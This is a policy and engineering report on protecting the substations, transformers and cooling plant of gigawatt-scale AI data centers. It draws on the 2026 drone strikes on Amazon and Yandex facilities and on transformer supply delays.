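# Protecting the power, transformers and cooling of AI data centers

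## What does a gigawatt data center need from outside its walls?

An AI data center is a group of buildings full of computers that train and run artificial intelligence models. The computers stand in cabinets called racks, inside large halls, and need steady power and cooling. Both depend on heavy equipment outside the halls. A substation, which transfers electricity between lines and changes its voltage, connects the campus to the grid. Generators and batteries supply power during outages. Chillers, cooling towers or banks of fans release the heat into the outside air.

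In March 2026 Iranian drones struck three Amazon facilities in the Gulf. According to *Securing the Stack* (2026), a report by the think tank American Security Project, this was the first publicly confirmed military attack on AI-capable data centers. How well an owner can protect a data center depends first on what the equipment outside its walls does and where it has to stand.

### The size of the largest campuses

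A watt measures the rate at which something uses energy. A megawatt (MW) is a million watts, and a gigawatt (GW) is a thousand megawatts. *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) estimates that a gigawatt is enough for around a million American homes. It is by Epoch AI, a research group that estimates the size of AI campuses from satellite images, permits and company statements. Its *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) lists the three largest at about 1,037, 946 and 824 MW as of November.

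Those figures cover only the power used by computing hardware, which the industry calls IT power. A site also needs power for cooling and to cover electrical losses. To estimate a whole site's peak demand, Epoch AI multiplies IT power by about 1.2 for the biggest cloud companies and 1.4 for most others. If the lower factor applies, a campus with 1,037 MW of IT power needs roughly 1.24 GW from outside. A campus that draws 1 GW at its peak has roughly 710 to 830 MW for its computers, depending on the factor. Epoch AI says its estimates fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80% of the time.

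One gigawatt is a fair round number for the largest data centers today, though the largest will soon be much bigger. The largest campus under construction should reach about 2,263 MW of IT power in 2028, and Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the record for a single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024. By comparison, factories and other traditional large customers draw 50 to 500 MW, according to *MegaWatt Mayhem* (Enriquez-Contreras, Alam and colleagues, 2025). A single data center campus can now need its own substations and high-voltage lines, as well as the kind of contingency planning that utilities used to reserve for major power plants.

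### From the high-voltage line to the chip

The power in a circuit is voltage times current, and the heat lost in a wire grows with the square of the current. At 345,000 volts (345 kV), a transmission voltage used in the United States, a 1 GW campus needs about 1,800 amperes in each of a line's three conductors. At 13.8 kV it would need about 44,000 amperes, and the loss in the same wire would be 625 times as great. The high-voltage line therefore has to run all the way to the campus, and the equipment that lowers the voltage has to be there too, even if a distant site would be safer.

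At the substation, breakers and switches feed the main transformers. A transformer has two sets of copper windings around a steel core. Alternating current in one winding induces a current in the other, and the ratio of turns between them sets the new voltage. The main units on a gigawatt campus are large power transformers, meaning those rated at about 100 megavolt-amperes (a unit explained below) or more. Manufacturers usually build them to order, and a replacement can take years to arrive.

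In the normal design described in *Large Loads* (Meier, Wright and colleagues, 2026), the first transformers lower the utility's supply to medium voltage, around 11 to 15 kV, and a medium-voltage network carries it through the buildings. Backup generators connect at this level. Smaller transformers then lower the voltage again, to between 400 and 480 volts, for the computing halls.

Between those smaller transformers and the racks, many data centers have an uninterruptible power supply (UPS), a bank of batteries and converters that takes over at once when the grid fails. It lasts just long enough for the generators to start. Meier and colleagues report that one to two minutes is common for the largest cloud sites and ten to fifteen for sites with financial customers. Centers that mainly train AI models typically don't put their computers on a UPS. A training run periodically saves its state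 as a checkpoint, so a power failure erases only the work done since the last one, and the batteries would cost more than that work is worth. A training site can therefore tolerate many short interruptions that would breach a bank's contract, and the main threat to it is long-lasting damage.

Inside the rack, power supplies convert alternating current to direct current at around 50 volts. Further converters reduce it to about 12 volts and finally to about 1 volt at the chip. *From Grid to Chip* (Song, Kong and colleagues, 2026) traces each stage. Delivering the same power at a lower voltage takes more current, so a 1 MW rack would need about 20,000 amperes at 48 volts. Equipment makers are therefore moving toward distribution at 800 volts of direct current. *800 VDC Architecture*, a white paper by Huntington and Tu from the chip designer NVIDIA, presents this as an addition to today's 415-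 and 480-volt systems. Some of the newer designs use a single electronic device, the solid-state transformer, to convert medium voltage to 800 volts. That would remove bulky equipment from around the halls, but the device needs a medium-voltage supply, so the big transformers upstream would remain.

To guard against grid failures, data centers often ask for feeds from two separate substations and add diesel generators and batteries, Enriquez-Contreras and colleagues write, because many of them aim to be available 99.999% of the time, which allows only 5.3 minutes of downtime a year. Epoch AI's *Methodology* notes that backup generators often match a site's peak load, but that at the largest AI data centers their capacity is increasingly often much lower. Some campuses also have their own gas-fired power plants, which may or may not let them run while disconnected from the grid, a practice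 called islanding.

### From the chip to the outside air

Chips turn almost all the electricity they use into heat. A current AI rack holds dozens of chips and draws over 100 kilowatts, about ten times as much as a rack in an ordinary data center, and at that density air cannot carry the heat away fast enough. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* describes how liquid coolant instead flows through metal plates that sit directly on the chips, then transfers its heat to a separate loop of water through a heat exchanger called the coolant distribution unit. Pumps send the warmed water out of the hall.

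Heat rejection is the last step of cooling, in which heat passes to the air, water or ground outside. One common method combines a chiller, which works like a refrigerator, with a cooling tower, where some of the water evaporates and cools the rest. It needs a steady supply of water as well as power. An air-cooled chiller blows outside air over its own coils instead of using a tower, so it consumes far less water. A dry cooler is simpler than either, with fans that pull air across finned tubes carrying warm water. NVIDIA's *Reference Design Overview* describes a design based on liquid cooling at 45°C, which is warm enough for outdoor air to absorb the heat in a wider range of conditions without full chilling.

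Cooling systems need electricity to run their compressors, pumps and fans, which can take as much as 10 to 20% of total consumption, according to Song and colleagues. NVIDIA's *DSX Facilities Infrastructure Reference Design Overview* describes dedicated medium-voltage circuits that feed the utility buildings housing the chillers and pumps. Losing the power supply therefore disrupts cooling too, and a site that loses only its cooling cannot use the electricity it still has.

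### What one spare transformer buys

Transformers are rated in megavolt-amperes (MVA) rather than megawatts because they have to carry all of the current, including any that delivers no energy. When voltage and current in an alternating-current circuit rise and fall out of step, part of the current only moves energy back and forth. The power factor is the ratio of megawatts, which measure the useful power, to megavolt-amperes, which measure the total load on the transformer.

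A campus that draws 1 GW at a power factor of 0.95 places a load of 1,000 MW ÷ 0.95, or about 1,053 MVA, on its main transformers. If each transformer is rated at 300 MVA, the campus needs four, because three can carry only 900 MVA, while four can carry 1,200. Engineers use N for the number of units needed to carry the full load. An N+1 design has one more, so this campus would have five.

| Transformers working | Capacity (MVA) | Load they can carry (MW) | Shortfall (MW) |
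|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1,500 | 1,425 | none |
| 4 | 1,200 | 1,140 | none |
| 3 | 900 | 855 | 145 |
| 2 | 600 | 570 | 430 |

Losing one transformer makes no difference to the computers. Losing two leaves 855 MW, and the operator has to switch off about a seventh of the load. That is unpleasant but a long way from a dead campus. (The arithmetic assumes that the substation can pass the load of a lost unit to the others, which is a matter of how its owner designed it.)

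Builders install spare transformers at this scale. Mortenson, an American contractor, built a 1 GW, 345 kV substation in 2025 and 2026 that covers 12.5 acres and has five main transformers, with a spare that runs alongside the others. Three of the five were temporary units at first because the permanent ones had not yet arrived. Huntington and Tu describe the same kind of redundancy at a much smaller scale, in racks with four power feeds, any three of which are enough.

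The case for N+1 rests on how rarely two transformers are out of service at once. Suppose, for illustration, that each transformer is out 1% of the time, independently of the others. A campus that needs four transformers and has no spare falls short of full power about 4% of the time. With a fifth, it falls short only when two or more are out together, which happens about 0.1% of the time, or one-fortieth as often.

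That calculation assumes that transformers fail independently. This is nearly true of failures from wear and manufacturing faults, but not of deliberate attacks, because someone who can damage one transformer may well be able to damage the one beside it. A fire or a false command to the controls can also disable several at once. When one cause disables both the main unit and its backup, engineers call it a common-mode failure. The 0.1% figure is therefore a sound basis for planning maintenance but almost useless for estimating the risk from sabotage.

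### What stands in the open

Much of an AI data center is outdoors, which makes satellite images useful to Epoch AI. Cooling units surround the halls or sit on their roofs, backup generators stand in rows alongside, and the substation is usually an open slab with equipment and cables on top. Some owners enclose this equipment, and the practice varies by country. In China, a rectangular building often covers the substation. Amazon's standard data center shows no obvious cooling fans from above, though Epoch AI expects that design to become less workable as power densities rise.

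These exceptions suggest that substations are built in the open air partly by custom. An owner who is willing to pay can put a roof over one, though the roof would not necessarily stop anything. Cooling equipment, however, would not work if it were completely enclosed. As Epoch AI explains, it has to release hot air or water vapor to the atmosphere, and there is too much heat to blow out through the sides of the building.

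### Three forms of protection, and the threats they face

Hardening means strengthening equipment or its surroundings, for example with walls, roofs or barriers, so that it survives an attack in place. Burial moves the equipment below ground, where soil and rock shield it. Duplication means keeping spare units, supply routes or whole sites so that work continues when some equipment fails. N+1 is the cheapest kind of duplication. The American Security Project argues that a fully fault-tolerant data center needs at least 2N, a complete second set of everything, which in the example above would mean eight transformers instead of five. For the most extreme threats, it wants the second set in another data center, perhaps hundreds of miles away.

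The protection worth buying depends on the attacker. Vandals and protesters mostly come on foot, carrying little. The American Security Project reports that protesters and anti-AI groups have already attacked generators and other outdoor power equipment in the United States. Fences, cameras and guards are a reasonable defense against most such attacks, and a spare unit covers much of the remaining risk.

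Fences do much less to stop a saboteur who has a staff pass. According to industry surveys cited by the American Security Project, insider breaches are five times as frequent as breaches from outside. The figure does not separate damage to power and cooling equipment from theft or spying, so it is weak evidence about transformers, but it suggests that a security plan consisting only of perimeter walls pays too little attention to insiders. The saboteur may also work for a foreign government and have more patience and better information than a protester.

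Drones can fly over a fence, but screens and concrete structures may stop small ones, which carry a limited charge. A large missile carries far more explosive, so a wall that stops a drone may fail against it. Against such a missile, a second transformer in the same yard is a poor backup, and a second site is a much better one.

Concrete doesn't stop a cyberattack, because the intruder reaches the controls of breakers, pumps or chillers through a network. Spares that run the same software as the main units may fail with them, and distance between sites helps little when one network manages both. *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, from the policy institute IAPS, describes a slower attack in which an adversary tampers with cables, cooling or power systems before installation. It also finds that no security standard exists specifically for AI data centers, so each owner largely decides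 which of these attackers to plan for.

### Are these systems harder to protect than the halls?

Many writers on the subject assume that a data center's power and cooling are harder to defend than the halls containing the chips, but this assumption needs testing. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Data Centers at Risk* treats transformers as central to the danger and recommends physical defenses comparable to those of strategic ports and air bases. However, its evidence is mostly about shortages and slow deliveries, which is useful for estimating how long a loss would last but much less useful for judging how easily an attacker could cause one.

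The engineering offers better support for the premise. A hall can have thick walls and a solid roof, but a cooling plant needs open air. A substation occupies acres and serves many halls, so damage there can idle undamaged computers, while damage to one hall can leave the others running.

A spare transformer costs far less than a proportionate reserve of servers. Epoch AI estimates that a gigawatt of IT power takes about $38 billion of capital, with $26 billion for servers and networks and $12 billion for buildings, land and utility works. The load requires four transformers, so a fifth adds a 25% margin. The same margin in servers and networks would cost about $6.5 billion. Losing the transformers would also idle the chips without destroying them. A transformer yard could therefore be harder to shield than a computing hall but much cheaper to back up, provided the backup survives whatever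 hit the original.

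## What failed when data centers were attacked?

Military attacks in 2026 damaged data centers in the United Arab Emirates (UAE), Bahrain, Ukraine and Russia. These attacks provide the best available evidence on whether power and cooling equipment is more exposed than the data halls. The evidence is limited because almost everything known about the damage comes from the companies that own the sites, and companies that expect more drone attacks have good reason to disclose little.

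### Amazon in the Gulf

Before sunrise on 1 March 2026, Iranian Shahed drones hit two data centers in the UAE belonging to Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud computing business, and debris from a nearby strike damaged a third in Bahrain, according to *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure*, published by the British defense think tank RUSI. The paper considers it highly likely that Iran targeted the UAE sites deliberately.

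Amazon was slow to describe the damage. For the first 24 hours, according to the business newsletter EnterpriseAM, it mentioned only "objects" that had caused "sparks and fire." The technology news site The Stack reports that nearly 36 hours passed between Amazon's first notice of disruption and the status update that described the damage. The company declined to answer questions outside its status page.

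The update listed structural damage, disrupted power delivery and, in some cases, water damage from firefighting, but did not cover cooling separately. The Record's *Iranian drone strikes hit Amazon data centers in Gulf, disrupting cloud services* reports that local fire departments shut off the power and the generators while they fought fires that debris had started. At least part of the power loss was therefore a safety measure, and it doesn't show whether any transformer or generator broke. Spare transformers can't prevent this kind of common-mode failure, in which a site with a working grid connection and working generators loses power because firefighters need both off.

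Amazon plans for the loss of a building. It divides each of its cloud regions into at least three availability zones, each consisting of one or more data centers with their own power, cooling and network connections. Chan (2026), in *Iran's revenge*, explains that the zones of a region lie within 100 kilometers of each other. Customers can spread their work across zones so that it continues if one zone fails. This design also assumes that failures are independent, in this case failures of whole buildings. The March strikes hit two of the three UAE zones, and one zone in Bahrain had a prolonged power outage. About 60 of Amazon's services had problems. Christian (2026), in *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions*, concludes that the standard methods of cloud redundancy failed because the attacks damaged several sites at once.

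On 3 March Amazon said recovery in the UAE was progressing. In April, however, new attacks damaged a second zone in the Bahrain region and took the whole region offline, according to ServerNews' *Иран всё-таки «добил» облако AWS в Бахрейне* (2026), a Russian trade report based on coverage in The Register. An update of 30 April put full restoration several months away. By then Amazon had waived all March usage charges in both regions, at an estimated cost of $150 million, according to Slashdot's *Amazon Stuck With Months of Repairs After Drone Strikes On Data Centers*, which cites Ars Technica.

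On 15 September, 198 days after the first strikes, Amazon announced that it could not restore resources and data that customers had kept only in one of the UAE zones or only in the Bahrain region. It was still working on the other two UAE zones and promised an update on restoring services "in the coming months" (Haranas, 2026, *AWS 'Unable To Restore' Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes*). ServerNews reports that news about Bahrain should come in early 2027. By 15 September, most customers had resumed work in other regions, using backups or copies of data they could still reach.

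The only firm conclusion about time is that parts of both regions were out of service for more than six months. That outage should not be attributed to a single drone strike. Tom's Hardware's *Amazon's Middle East data centers damaged by Iran drone and missile attacks* describes several rounds of drone and missile strikes on the sites, and Iran claimed another hit on Bahrain in the summer. Amazon has not said which attack did which damage, or how much of the delay came from repairs and how much from the danger of rebuilding in a war zone.

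### Yandex and the Ukrainian data centers

In late September 2026, Russian attacks damaged at least six Ukrainian data centers and equipment belonging to the telecom operators Kyivstar and Ukrtelecom. A strike on 23 September cut off fixed-line internet for about 100,000 households in and around Kyiv. Antoniuk (2026), in *Ukraine strikes third Yandex data center, disrupting digital services across Russia*, lists several of the affected operators but does not itemize the damage. The household outage doesn't show that anything in a computing hall failed, because damage to network equipment could have caused it.

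Ukraine gave these attacks as its reason for sending drones against data centers belonging to Yandex, which runs Russia's best-known search engine and many of the country's taxi, delivery, payment and cloud services. "We always respond in kind," President Volodymyr Zelensky told reporters in October, after the drone strikes had begun.

Ukraine attacked three of Yandex's six data centers in four days. The first strike, on the night of 7 to 8 October, started a fire at Sasovo in the Ryazan region, and Yandex shut the site down. On 9 October, drones hit Kaluga, where the attack disabled several modules but did not halt the whole site, according to Meduza's *Ukraine knocked out key Yandex data centers* (2026). The third strike, on the night of 10 to 11 October, completely stopped the data center in Vladimir. The three sites together have a capacity of about 115 MW, roughly a ninth of a gigawatt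 campus.

The effects were widespread even though little capacity was involved. People could not order taxis or food, and some could not access their money in Yandex Pay. The problems affected at least six countries. Yandex Cloud, which had about 64,000 customers, advised them not to rely solely on switching between parts of its own infrastructure. Like Amazon's customers in the Gulf, they had backups designed for one failure at a time.

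Yandex's services came back much faster than those in the Gulf. By 29 October, three weeks after the first strike, Yandex had restored the key functions of all its services, according to *«Яндекс» после атак на дата-центры восстановил ключевые функции всех сервисов* (2026), a report in the Russian business daily Ведомости. By 2 December it had restored access to 99.99% of the files on Yandex Disk, its storage service for the public, according to Ведомости's *«Яндекс» рассказал, как проходило восстановление после атак ВСУ на ЦОДы* (2026).

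Those dates measure how fast Yandex could restore its services, which could run elsewhere before the damaged buildings were repaired. The company was spreading its cloud over new, independent locations in the Russian regions, according to ServerNews' *Доступ более чем к 97 % данных Yandex Cloud восстановлен* (2026), and it still had three undamaged data centers.

Replacing the hardware will take longer. The Insider's *Replacing equipment at Yandex data centers damaged by Ukrainian drones* (2026) cites an estimate from the newspaper Kommersant that deliveries of replacement equipment could take up to six months. The estimate comes from a single source in the IT industry, and Yandex has not said how much it needs to replace. It is also unclear what "equipment" covers. The market participants quoted alongside the estimate were talking about servers, and said it would be nearly impossible to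 obtain a significant volume before the end of 2026. The estimate is therefore a poor guide to how long it takes to rebuild a substation.

The same report has the best evidence of what other owners think is exposed. Some Russian data centers are already improving the defenses around their external engineering infrastructure, the plant outside the halls, and operators have begun to buy anti-drone equipment. The sources gave no designs or costs, but they expect customers to eventually pay through higher cloud prices. These operators may well know more than the public about the damage at Yandex. But an owner whose halls already have walls would naturally start by protecting the equipment that has none, so their choice does not prove that the outside plant failed.

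### Did soot reach the supercomputers?

All three of Yandex's supercomputers, which the company uses partly to train AI models, were in the data centers that Ukraine attacked. The most disputed question about the damage was whether it reached the supercomputers. The dispute matters to this report because it involves a way a cooling system could carry damage into a hall that the fire never reached.

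Four specialists who spoke to the science publication T-invariant were convinced that Yandex's computing capacity had suffered serious damage. Meduza published the full article as *Ukrainian strikes on Yandex's data centers could set back Russia's AI development* (2026). The specialists reasoned from Yandex's use of direct free cooling, in which fans draw in outside air, pass it through filters and blow it straight through the server racks. If there is a fire nearby, the air may carry soot and ash. Carbon conducts electricity, so particles can cause short circuits by bridging the narrow gaps between the conducting tracks on a circuit board. Other products of the fire can corrode the connectors. According to the article's estimates, cleaning could take months, and replacing ruined NVIDIA chips could take years because they are so scarce in Russia.

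The specialists acknowledged that much depends on the state of the filters. They also thought that liquid cooling would have offered better protection. Yandex had announced over the summer that it was starting to install liquid cooling, using extra racks with heat exchangers so that it wouldn't have to rebuild the halls, but the specialists doubted that it had finished.

Yandex contradicted them on 26 October, saying that all three supercomputers were unharmed and that it had moved them to more secure locations. The Moscow Times' *Yandex Supercomputers Unscathed After Ukrainian Strikes, Company Says* (2026) quotes the company's plans for the machines "once brought back online," so they were not yet running.

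Yandex's statement about its three supercomputers deserves more weight than the specialists' inference. Yandex had access to the machines, while the specialists reasoned from the cooling design and the fact of a fire, with no reported inspection. The statement is also specific and will be hard to maintain if the supercomputers never return to service. However, Yandex had customers and investors to reassure, and three days later it withdrew its revenue forecast for the year. Its statement also doesn't cover the thousands of ordinary servers in the same buildings, for which the specialists' mechanism remains plausible.

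If Yandex is right, the attacks left its AI computers intact but idle for weeks. This fits the premise that the chips survive and the site around them fails. But Yandex has not explained whether it moved the computers because the old sites lacked power, because they lacked cooling, or because it expected the drones to return.

### Power, cooling and halls compared

| Attacks | Power | Cooling | Halls and servers |
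|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon, UAE and Bahrain | Supply disrupted; fire crews cut power and generators; long outage in one Bahrain zone. No public detail on transformers | No public account | Structural damage, water damage, permanent loss of some data |
| Yandex, three sites | Reported outage in the Vladimir region. No public detail on substations or generators | No public account; specialists feared soot in the air intake | Fire at Sasovo; modules knocked out at Kaluga; some storage damaged beyond recovery |
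| Ukrainian data centers | No public account | No public account | At least six sites damaged, with no breakdown |

The evidence of power outages is stronger than the evidence of broken power equipment. Neither company has reported a destroyed transformer. At Vladimir, the fault may have been outside the data center's site. Two federal information systems went into emergency mode after the third strike, and The Insider reports that Russia's agricultural watchdog, which is responsible for the systems, linked this to a power outage in the region. It is not known whether that outage also stopped the data center or whether the agency was loosely describing the data center's own failure.

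Cooling is the largest gap in what has been reported. A company whose site has lost power has little reason to report on cooling separately, since the two stop together, so the cooling plant may have been damaged even if no one mentioned it. There is also no report of a hall that kept its power but had to shut down because it was overheating.

Yandex's data loss is direct evidence of damage to halls and servers. On 10 November the company announced that it had restored all but 2.84% of customer data in its cloud and could not recover the rest. It blamed "critical damage to equipment" and the lack of backups on the platform (Meduza, *Yandex admits it cannot restore nearly 3% of customer data*, 2026). The loss could come to about 100,000 terabytes. Disks keep their contents when the power goes off, so a blackout alone does not explain a loss on this scale. Blast, fire, water or soot must have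 damaged the storage itself. The 2.84% figure probably understates the physical damage, because customers who used the cloud's backup tools lost nothing, even if the machines holding their original files burned.

Amazon could have lost data in Bahrain even if most of its servers there survived. The damage spanned several zones and exceeded what its multi-zone services are designed to withstand, according to InfoQ's *AWS Cannot Restore Data Held Only in Damaged Middle East Availability Zones* (2026). Such a service may split each file into pieces, store them in different zones, and rebuild the file from any large enough subset. If too many pieces are lost, the file cannot be rebuilt, even if the disks holding the remaining pieces are undamaged. The structural damage and the water inside the buildings are better evidence than the data loss that the harm reached the data halls.

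### Do the attacks support the premise?

The attacks are evidence against the premise that attackers can reach power and cooling equipment but not the computers. They damaged data halls in both the Gulf and Russia, and the losses that the owners describe as permanent are of stored data. As far as outsiders can tell, an extra transformer would not have kept any of these sites running. Amazon's buildings had structural damage and firefighters had cut their power, while Yandex had to replace burnt equipment.

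It is impossible to tell from these cases which part of a data center is more likely to be damaged, because neither company has published a map of the damage and outside analysts have mostly written about strategy. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Ukraine's Attacks on Russian Data Centers Lay Bare a Global Risk*, for instance, attributes the exposure of data centers to their size, fixed locations and interdependent systems. It treats the site as one large target that is hard to defend and slow to replace. That fits the known damage better than the idea that the halls are sturdy and only the power and cooling equipment around them is fragile. Planners in the UAE have the same concern about whole sites, and a ten-square-mile AI campus there that Iran had threatened is reportedly under review.

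The cases are a much weaker test of the claim that power equipment takes longest to replace. Yandex's three sites average about 38 MW. At a power factor of 0.95, that is about 40 MVA, far below the 100 MVA at which a transformer counts as large. Even if the whole 115 MW were at one site, the load would be only 121 MVA, which an owner could divide between several smaller transformers. Yandex therefore probably had no large power transformers to lose, so its recovery is weak evidence of how a gigawatt campus that depends on four or five of them would recover. Soot may also be less of a problem in a liquid-cooled AI hall, which does not need to blow outside air through its racks to remove most of the heat.

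The halls did badly in these attacks, but that does not show that halls are hard to protect. Amazon's physical security consists of guards, fences, cameras and alarms, which Chan notes are meant to keep out intruders, not stop missiles. There is no report that the Yandex halls had special armor. The attacks therefore compared ordinary halls with ordinary outdoor plant. No reported attack has yet hit a data center with armored halls, so the argument that halls are easier to shield than cooling plant remains untested.

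## Why does a large transformer take years to replace?

Most of the delay in replacing a large power transformer is time spent in a queue, which an owner who already has a suitable spare can skip. No company has reported losing one of these transformers in an attack on a data center, so the evidence on replacement times comes from manufacturers' order books, a 2012 American installation drill, and Ukraine, where Russian strikes on the power grid have damaged many transformers.

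### How a factory builds one

A large power transformer is about the size of a two-story house and can weigh 400 tons, according to Fortune's *America’s grid upgrade hinges on a 400-ton machine designed in the 1800s* (2026). Its core is made of thin sheets of grain-oriented electrical steel, whose crystals line up so that it magnetizes with little loss. An insulating coating on each sheet stops stray currents from circulating through the metal and heating it. Workers wrap copper conductor in paper and wind it into coils that fit around the core. To lower 345 kV to 13.8 kV, a transformer needs roughly 25 turns on the high-voltage side for each turn on the low-voltage side.

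Paper insulation works well only when it is very dry, so the factory bakes the core and windings before sealing them in a steel tank and filling it with oil. The oil adds insulation and carries heat to radiators outside the tank. Each conductor enters the tank through a bushing, an insulator that separates it from the grounded metal wall. Many transformers also have a tap changer, which switches a few turns in or out of a winding to keep the output voltage steady when the supply voltage changes.

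Before delivery, the manufacturer measures the transformer's losses and heating. It also applies voltages far above the normal level, including brief surges that imitate lightning. If the unit fails a test, workers may have to take it apart and rebuild it.

Buyers specify the voltages, the capacity and often the dimensions, so manufacturers design most large transformers to order. The trade publication Utility Dive, citing the president's National Infrastructure Advisory Council (NIAC), reports that the US power system contains more than 80,000 types of transformer. This variety makes mass production difficult and means that an idle transformer at one site often won't suit another.

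Moving the finished transformer is a separate project. Crews drain the oil and carry it separately to reduce the weight. Permits for the heaviest loads take weeks because American states first have to study whether the roads and bridges can bear them (T&D World, *Ready to Roll*, 2013). One 150-tonne transformer, nearly five meters tall, could not use every road or bridge on its way to Ukraine (Shevchuk, *Ukraine has received a 150-tonne transformer worth $4.3 million from international partners*).

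### Where the time goes

Buyers now wait much longer than the work itself takes. Chopra and Boucher's *Supply shortages and an inflexible market* puts the average lead time in 2021, from order to delivery, at around 50 weeks, including design, materials, construction and testing. If 50 weeks is still enough for the work, then 78 weeks of a 128-week wait, about 60%, come from queues for factory space and parts.

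The head of the power company DTEK Odesa told Ukrinform that Ukrainian factories once needed only six to eight months to make a transformer (*It takes year to manufacture and deliver new transformer, says DTEK*). DTEK Odesa runs a local distribution network, so he was probably describing smaller units than those on a gigawatt campus. His figure still supports the view that building a transformer takes months rather than years.

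A factory can order parts while its engineers finish the design, so the slowest part sets the earliest possible delivery date. Bushings alone can take two years, according to an interview with the head of the equipment maker Trench Group (Patel, 2026, *Can U.S. High-Voltage Grid Equipment Supply Keep Pace With 765-kV Expansion*). Core steel is another constraint, since only one American mill produces it. The price of core steel roughly doubled between January 2020 and 2024, while the price of copper rose by about half. Manufacturers also report that they can't find enough skilled workers.

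Established transformer makers have little reason to build new factories that might stand empty in the next slump, even though prices are high. A factory can take decades to break even, as Chopra and Boucher explain, and these makers already have full order books and better margins. Wood Mackenzie's *4 years into a difficult transformers market in the US* reports that margins on power transformers have quadrupled.

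Patrick Tarver, a broker who sells transformers from many factories, rejects this account. "There is not a shortage," he told POWER Magazine in *Transformers in 2026*. He says he can deliver a standard substation transformer of any voltage class 12 to 14 months after the buyer approves the drawings. He blames utilities for considering only suppliers on their approved lists.

Tarver has a commercial interest in saying so, and he starts counting after the initial design work, while Wood Mackenzie counts from the order. Even with a few months added for design, his figure would be well below the average. It is hard to reconcile with two-year waits for bushings unless his factories hold stock or buy from less busy suppliers. Utilities also have good reasons to be choosy, including test standards, cybersecurity and rules on domestic content. He may be right about some orders, so a data center owner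 with a damaged substation would be wise to call a few brokers, but not to base a recovery plan on his figure, which POWER Magazine could not readily verify.

### Average waits and the longest ones

Reports of two-year and four-year waits can both be accurate, because some give an average and others give the longest wait on the market. Most of the averages come from the consulting firm Wood Mackenzie, including those in its *Making the connection* (2025). The most recent average is from *Grid Supply Chain Security* (2026), published in November by the Climate Leadership Council, an American policy group. The longest waits come mainly from NIAC's *Addressing the Critical Shortage of Power Transformers* (2024), Behr's *Data center surge is driving up transformer costs* (2025), and a pv magazine report that cites the consulting firm PwC.

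| Period | Average wait | Longest reported wait | Sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | about 50 weeks | – | Chopra and Boucher |
| 2024 | 120 weeks | 210 weeks; 5 years at one US factory | Chopra and Boucher; NIAC |
| Early 2025 | 138 weeks | – | Wood Mackenzie |
| Mid-2025 | 128 weeks | 4 years | Wood Mackenzie; Behr |
| 2026 | 2.5 years (about 130 weeks) | 4 years | Climate Leadership Council; pv magazine |

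The average wait more than doubled between 2021 and 2024 and has changed little since. The four-year waits in this year's news are slightly shorter than the earlier figure of 210 weeks, so they are not a new peak. The Climate Leadership Council doesn't name the survey behind the 2026 average, and the figure may date from 2025.

The operator of a gigawatt campus will probably wait longer than average for a transformer. An official at the manufacturer Hitachi Energy told Utility Dive that transmission-scale units took three to six years, with specialized designs at the upper end. Campuses that build their own power plants also need generator step-up transformers, which raise a plant's output to the voltage of the network. The wait for those averaged 143 weeks in mid-2025 according to Wood Mackenzie, or 144 in POWER Magazine's account of the same survey.

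### Will new factories end the queue?

American demand for power transformers rose 119% between 2019 and 2025, and demand for generator step-up units rose 274%, according to Wood Mackenzie figures in POWER Magazine. The firm estimated that supply in 2025 would fall 30% short of demand. Data centers, new power plants and the replacement of old transformers all contribute to the demand.

The United States imports about 80% of its large power transformers, according to the Climate Leadership Council. Mexico is the biggest supplier of transformers overall, with 34% of imports by value. Transformers from Mexico are easier to deliver because they don't have to cross an ocean, but a trade dispute could lengthen the wait for a replacement.

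A Johns Hopkins University study published in November 2026 tried to measure that risk, and *JPMorgan pegs the U.S. grid fix at $1 trillion* (Tuddenham, 2026) reports the main results. If electricity demand keeps growing fast, the country will be almost 15% short of transformers over the next four years. A trade disruption that cut materials from unstable partners by up to 70% would widen the gap to about 25%. If demand grows modestly, there would be enough transformers. Data centers could account for as much as two-thirds of the expected shortfall in grid equipment, so the forecast depends heavily on how many planned campuses developers build.

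Manufacturers have committed nearly $2 billion to North American plants since 2023. Siemens Energy expects to start making large transformers in North Carolina in early 2027, and has raised its planned investment there from $150 million to $421 million. Hitachi Energy is spending $457 million on a plant in Virginia that should become the largest US producer of large transformers by 2028. It is also spending CA$270 million to nearly triple output at a factory in Quebec.

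Hitachi's newest project will help a gigawatt campus much less. *Hitachi to double US production of small and medium-sized power transformers* (Walton, 2026) reports that the Mississippi plant will make units of 10 to 160 MVA for voltages up to 230 kV, but the campus in the earlier example uses 300 MVA units at 345 kV. *Transformer Supply Crunch Isn't Solved by 2029* (Kowalski, 2026) reports that the project will cost $528 million and start production in 2029.

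With an average wait, a transformer ordered in December 2026 would arrive around June 2029. The Virginia and North Carolina plants should be running by then, but they will probably spend their first years filling existing orders.

### Getting a transformer in an emergency

The published lead times are for customers who join the back of the queue. An owner in an emergency may be able to pay to move up. Tuddenham quotes Yury Dvorkin, who led the Johns Hopkins study, as saying, "Transformers will first be delivered to whoever can pay the highest premium." pv magazine reports that some developers already buy production slots before they have chosen a site. A company with several campuses under construction could send the next transformer due for delivery to the damaged campus, if the designs match. This would delay new computers at another site but could keep existing ones running.

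Repairing a damaged transformer can also avoid the wait for a new one. Crews can fix light damage on site if they have the parts, but a badly damaged unit has to go back to a workshop, which means moving a very heavy load twice. pv magazine reports that some buyers use refurbished transformers until new ones arrive. They still have to find units with suitable voltages and enough capacity.

Ukraine has tried most of these methods while under attack. Lithuania donated at least two large autotransformers, a type in which the two voltages share part of a winding. The second was rated at 200 MVA and weighed almost 200 tonnes, according to Enlit World's *Lithuanian TSO aids Ukraine transmission grid*. Ukraine could use it because the two countries' grids operate at the same voltages. A new one would have cost more than €2.5 million and taken about two years. The donated unit could supply up to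 200,000 households, according to ReBuild Ukraine's *Ukraine received a second powerful autotransformer from Lithuania*.

Even donated equipment can take a long time to arrive. Moving a complete power plant from Lithuania to Ukraine took 11 months and 149 deliveries, according to Ukrinform's *Ukraine receives thermal power plant from Lithuania via EU Civil Protection Mechanism*. The heaviest loads, which included transformers, weighed about 172 tonnes each. A single transformer should take much less time than a whole plant, but the case suggests that delivery estimates should include more than the time on the road.

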